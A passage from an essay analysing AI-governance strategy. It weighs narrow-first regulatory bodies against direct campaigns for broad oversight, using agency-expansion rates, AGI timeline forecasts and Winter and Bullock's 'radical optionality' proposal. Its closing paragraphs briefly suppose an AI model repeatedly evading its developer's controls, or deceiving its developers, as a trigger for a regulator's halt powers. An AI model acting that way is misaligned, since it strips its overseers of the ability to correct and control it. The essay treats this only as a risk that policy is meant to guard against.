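The FDA waited 32 years for the law that gave it control over new drugs, which suggests a rate of 1/32 per year. The CDC took four years to expand from malaria to most communicable diseases, which suggests 1/4 per year. Over five years, w is about 14% at the FDA's rate and 71% at the CDC's. If q is 0.6 and u is 0.5, the whole narrow route has about a 4% chance of success at the FDA's rate and 21% at the CDC's. A direct campaign with a 10% chance of success would be the better choice at the FDA's rate but not at the CDC's.

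These figures are only illustrations, and a rate estimated from a single case is unreliable. By the usual statistical standard, one wait of four years is consistent with an average wait of about one to 158 years. Relying on successes also overstates the rate, because people remember the CDC for having widened. If only one narrow body in four could ever widen, the 21% would fall to about 5%. The risk of closure matters less over such a short period. A 5% risk each year would reduce the CDC-like value of w only from 71% to about 65%.

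The CDC's rate is also too high, because the agency gained hardly any power to give orders, so the FDA's slower rate is a better guide for a body that must eventually be able to stop a training run. The FDA's rate may be too low for AI, because disasters speed up legislation and AI incidents have been frequent. But the Hugging Face breach did not widen CAISI's mandate, so a higher rate would be a guess.

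The choice of first threat affects u as much as an agency's history affects w. For a deepfake office, u might be 0.1, because its staff would learn little about how models behave. Even if the office widened at the CDC's rate, its chance would be about 4%, no better than that of a more suitable body widening at the FDA's rate.

A q of 0.6 may be too low for a narrow rule and too high for a well-funded body. Congress passed a law on intimate deepfakes, and in late November 2026 the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #196* that the United States now had a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Neither measure created an office that tests AI models, so a campaign could win several such rules without completing the first step of the strategy.

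It is hard to put a number on d because the direct campaign has produced bills and signatures but no law. Winter and Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argued in *Radical Optionality* in April that sweeping measures, such as a treaty against frontier AI development, had "no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future" in America or Europe. They also think such measures would be bad policy. They wrote before the summer's incidents and before legislators introduced bills against superintelligence in London and Washington. In December thezvi reported in *AI #197* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published a second essay on slowing frontier development, with a list of five things that AI legislation needs to include. These are signs that d has risen from a low level. The value of d is also higher for a law on inspections and emergency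 stops than for an outright ban.

Better forecasting may not settle these numbers soon. AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, but they still seem to do worse on conditional ones, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Both w and u are conditional probabilities. Advocates also want to know whether the narrow body would cause the wider oversight, which is even harder to forecast.

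### How forecasts change the answer

Forecasts of T differ widely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give one of the shortest in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In November they wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. By this they roughly mean AI good enough that a company would choose it alone over the best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

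Their biggest piece of evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI, but found that human researchers were still in control of the work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. METR also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

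The forecasters' estimates have changed quickly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known member, had moved his median date for a lesser milestone, fully automating coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the summer, even his version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that the group now infers from METR's report. Anyone who planned a campaign around the group's dates would have had to revise it repeatedly within one year.

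Other forecasts allow more time. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, after saying in December 2025 that it was five to ten years away. He also admitted using some urgent language partly to make governments take the subject more seriously.

*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares such forecasts with one from LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, whose median date for AGI was 2050. Under the panel's demanding definition, an AI system had to outperform the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The survey closed in May, before METR's assessment.

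Recent experience counts somewhat against the forecasts with the longest timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. But predicting 18 months of AI progress well doesn't guarantee a good forecast of when AI will match professionals at nearly everything.

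The best evidence for a longer T comes from how people use AI at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of only about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer. Rapid exponential growth would close a gap of that size quickly. If task lengths doubled every four months, they would grow more than a hundredfold in a little over two years. Naam's more important claim is that task lengths inside OpenAI have grown far more slowly than forecasters expected. If he is right, and the trend holds, T could be several years longer than the AI Futures Project expects.

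The table shows the narrow route's chance of success for several values of T, counted from the end of 2026, with q fixed at 0.6 and u at 0.5.

| Years available (T) | A source for this period | Wait like the FDA's | Wait like the CDC's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) | 1% | 7% |
| 2 | AGI in 2028, Hassabis's earlier date (Tom's Guide) | 2% | 12% |
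| 5 | None, the example above | 4% | 21% |
| 10 | Horizon that Winter and Bullock use for planning | 8% | 28% |
| 24 | AGI in 2050, LEAP's median (Lee) | 16% | 30% |

None of these dates is exactly T. A company might have a superhuman AI researcher for a while before people lose the ability to correct AI systems, but a regulator needs its powers some time before it must use them. A deliberate slowdown would lengthen T and help both routes.

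The table overstates the narrow route's chances over short periods because it leaves out the time needed to create the body. Suppose creating it takes two years and it then widens at the CDC's rate, while a direct campaign has a steady 3% chance of success each year. Within three years, the narrow route has a 7% chance of success and the direct campaign 9%. The narrow route leads by 16% to 14% at five years, and the two are level at 26% at ten. By twenty years, the direct campaign leads by 46% to 30%.

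The direct campaign does better over long periods partly because, in the calculation, advocates get only one attempt at the narrow body, so the narrow route's chance of success can never exceed q × u, or 30%. Real advocates could try again, and a body could replace unsuitable tools. The narrow route's disadvantage over short periods is more serious, because there may not be time to win one political victory after another. Britain and the United States already have institutes, so advocates there can skip the initial delay, but they would still need legislators to give those institutes powers.

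With only a year or two left, neither route has a good chance at these rates, and the difference between them matters less than whether anyone can slow development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. On this view, it is a mistake to rely on a plan that needs longer, or on one that fails if the decisive events come after 2027. This is a reason to combine a demand that could take effect quickly with work that would produce results over a decade.

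### Pursuing both at once

Advocates can pursue both routes. If the narrow route has a 21% chance of success, the direct campaign has a 10% chance, and neither affects the other, the chance that at least one succeeds is 29%.

Pursuing both routes at once, however, divides advocates' effort. If they split it equally and each campaign's chance of success falls by half, the combined chance is about 15%, worse than putting everything into the narrow route. Splitting makes sense only if each campaign keeps roughly 70% or more of its chance with half the effort. That is plausible when the two campaigns need different people, such as technical lawyers for a cyber bill and organisers for a public campaign, but much less so when a small staff does everything.

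Supporting a narrow bill that others have already written takes much less work than campaigning for one. Within a few days, a group that wants broad oversight can publish a statement or send a witness to a hearing. But some followers may wonder why a group that wants a ban on superintelligence is praising a rule about DNA orders.

Legislators' time is often scarcer than advocates' time. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in the United States in 2023. If Congress will pass at most one AI safety law in a session, a narrow bill may take the place of a broad one even if it takes advocates no effort. Combining the two avoids this problem. British MPs tried this when they attached a clause on superintelligence to a cyber bill.

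A narrow success may also raise the direct campaign's chance, d, by building momentum, or lower it by making politicians complacent. A narrow law that has passed helps the larger aim if the new chance of widening, w × u, outweighs any drop in d. At the FDA's rate over five years, w × u is about 7%. If complacency cut d from 10% to 6%, the law would still help slightly, but if it cut d to nearly zero, the law would do harm. The cut to 6% is a drop of two-fifths, about the same as the largest relative drop in support in the carbon tax experiments. However, a bill's chance of passing can fall faster than public support, for example if the lost supporters had given it a majority.

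A narrow body also has value even if it never widens. Suppose a working biosecurity office is worth a tenth as much as broad oversight. Advocates have a 60% chance of winning the office, so it adds six percentage points to the value of the narrow route. At the FDA's rate, this raises the route's value from 4% to about 10% of the value of guaranteed broad oversight, the same as a direct campaign with a 10% chance of success. Someone who mainly fears engineered pandemics would value the office far more and should start narrow even if it is unlikely to widen, while someone who thinks nearly all the danger comes from loss of control would value it at almost nothing. People with the same estimates of q, w, u and d can therefore reasonably disagree about where to start.

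### Building general capacity first

Winter and Bullock propose a third approach, which they call radical optionality. Governments would avoid strict rules for now, but build up the staff, information and legal tools to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Winter and Bullock assume that AI might bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what the AI systems involved will be like. They also assume that some government oversight of these systems is inevitable and that institutions take years to build. On these assumptions, a government that waits for unmistakable danger will start too late.

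Most of their proposals are modest. Large developers would publish some safety information and report more sensitive details to the government. Winter and Bullock say a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Outside auditors would later check whether companies were following their own safety policies. Employees could warn officials about serious dangers even if no company had broken the law. Congress would give CAISI a legal basis, more money and a wider mandate, and the government might keep a reserve corps of private experts for emergencies.

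They would also let regulators update definitions without a new law. A California bill vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Had the bill become law, the legislature would have had to pass another one to change the threshold.

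Unlike a narrow-first institution, this one would work on advanced AI in general from the start. Its staff would not have to persuade anyone that deception by a model counts as biosecurity, so u should be higher. If u were 0.9, q were still 0.6, and it waited as long as the FDA did for real powers, the chance over five years would be about 8% instead of 4%. The institution would also avoid the narrow budget and specialist staff that make a mission hard to change.

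Starting narrow can attract people who disagree about regulation. Bullock (2026) argues that those who want strict rules should still prefer it to the status quo, and Winter and Bullock encourage them to keep campaigning for more. Caleb Watney reaches a similar position in the AI policy essay *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, favouring measures that work across many possible timelines and quoting Winter and Bullock on building capable institutions.

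Libertarians might object that an agency given new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that information-gathering and hiring powers are hard for officials to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, because a government could use them against its political enemies. They cite the US government's dispute with Anthropic as an example of officials apparently misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime.

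The plan's most serious weakness is that it leaves out those powers. A well-informed agency could identify a dangerous system and have no authority to stop it. Winter and Bullock admit that preparation may at some point stop being enough. Congress would then have to legislate during the emergency, or the president would have to stretch an old law.

Their case for spending is also less decisive than they suggest. They argue that governments should spend almost without limit on this kind of preparation, because even a 5% chance of a useful result would justify the money. Campaigners for a ban could make the same argument for their proposal. Money is not the main constraint anyway, since Congress has so far given CAISI at most a small fraction of what large AI companies spend. Winter and Bullock complain that legislators treat bills for a federal testing programme as gestures with no serious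 chance of passing, which suggests that q may be no higher for general capacity than for a popular narrow rule.

Political control could weaken the capacity after the government has built it. A reader of Bullock's article pointed out that the Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will. An agency will find it harder to attract and keep independent experts if the president can replace its leaders over unwelcome findings. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* warns that the US government is adopting AI slowly, and could either become largely ineffective or rush to catch up after a crisis. Forethought therefore recommends also building some capacity outside the federal government. This would spread the risk, but the outside bodies would have no legal powers.

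Legislators could reduce the main weakness of starting narrow by passing conditional powers in advance. A law might let a regulator halt a model's use or further training if independent tests or incident records showed that the model had repeatedly evaded its developer's controls. Winter and Bullock list such conditional rules among their flexible tools. The regulator would then not have to wait for Congress in an emergency. But companies would probably fight a power to halt training almost as hard before its first use as after it, so starting narrow would lose much of its appeal as an easy first step.
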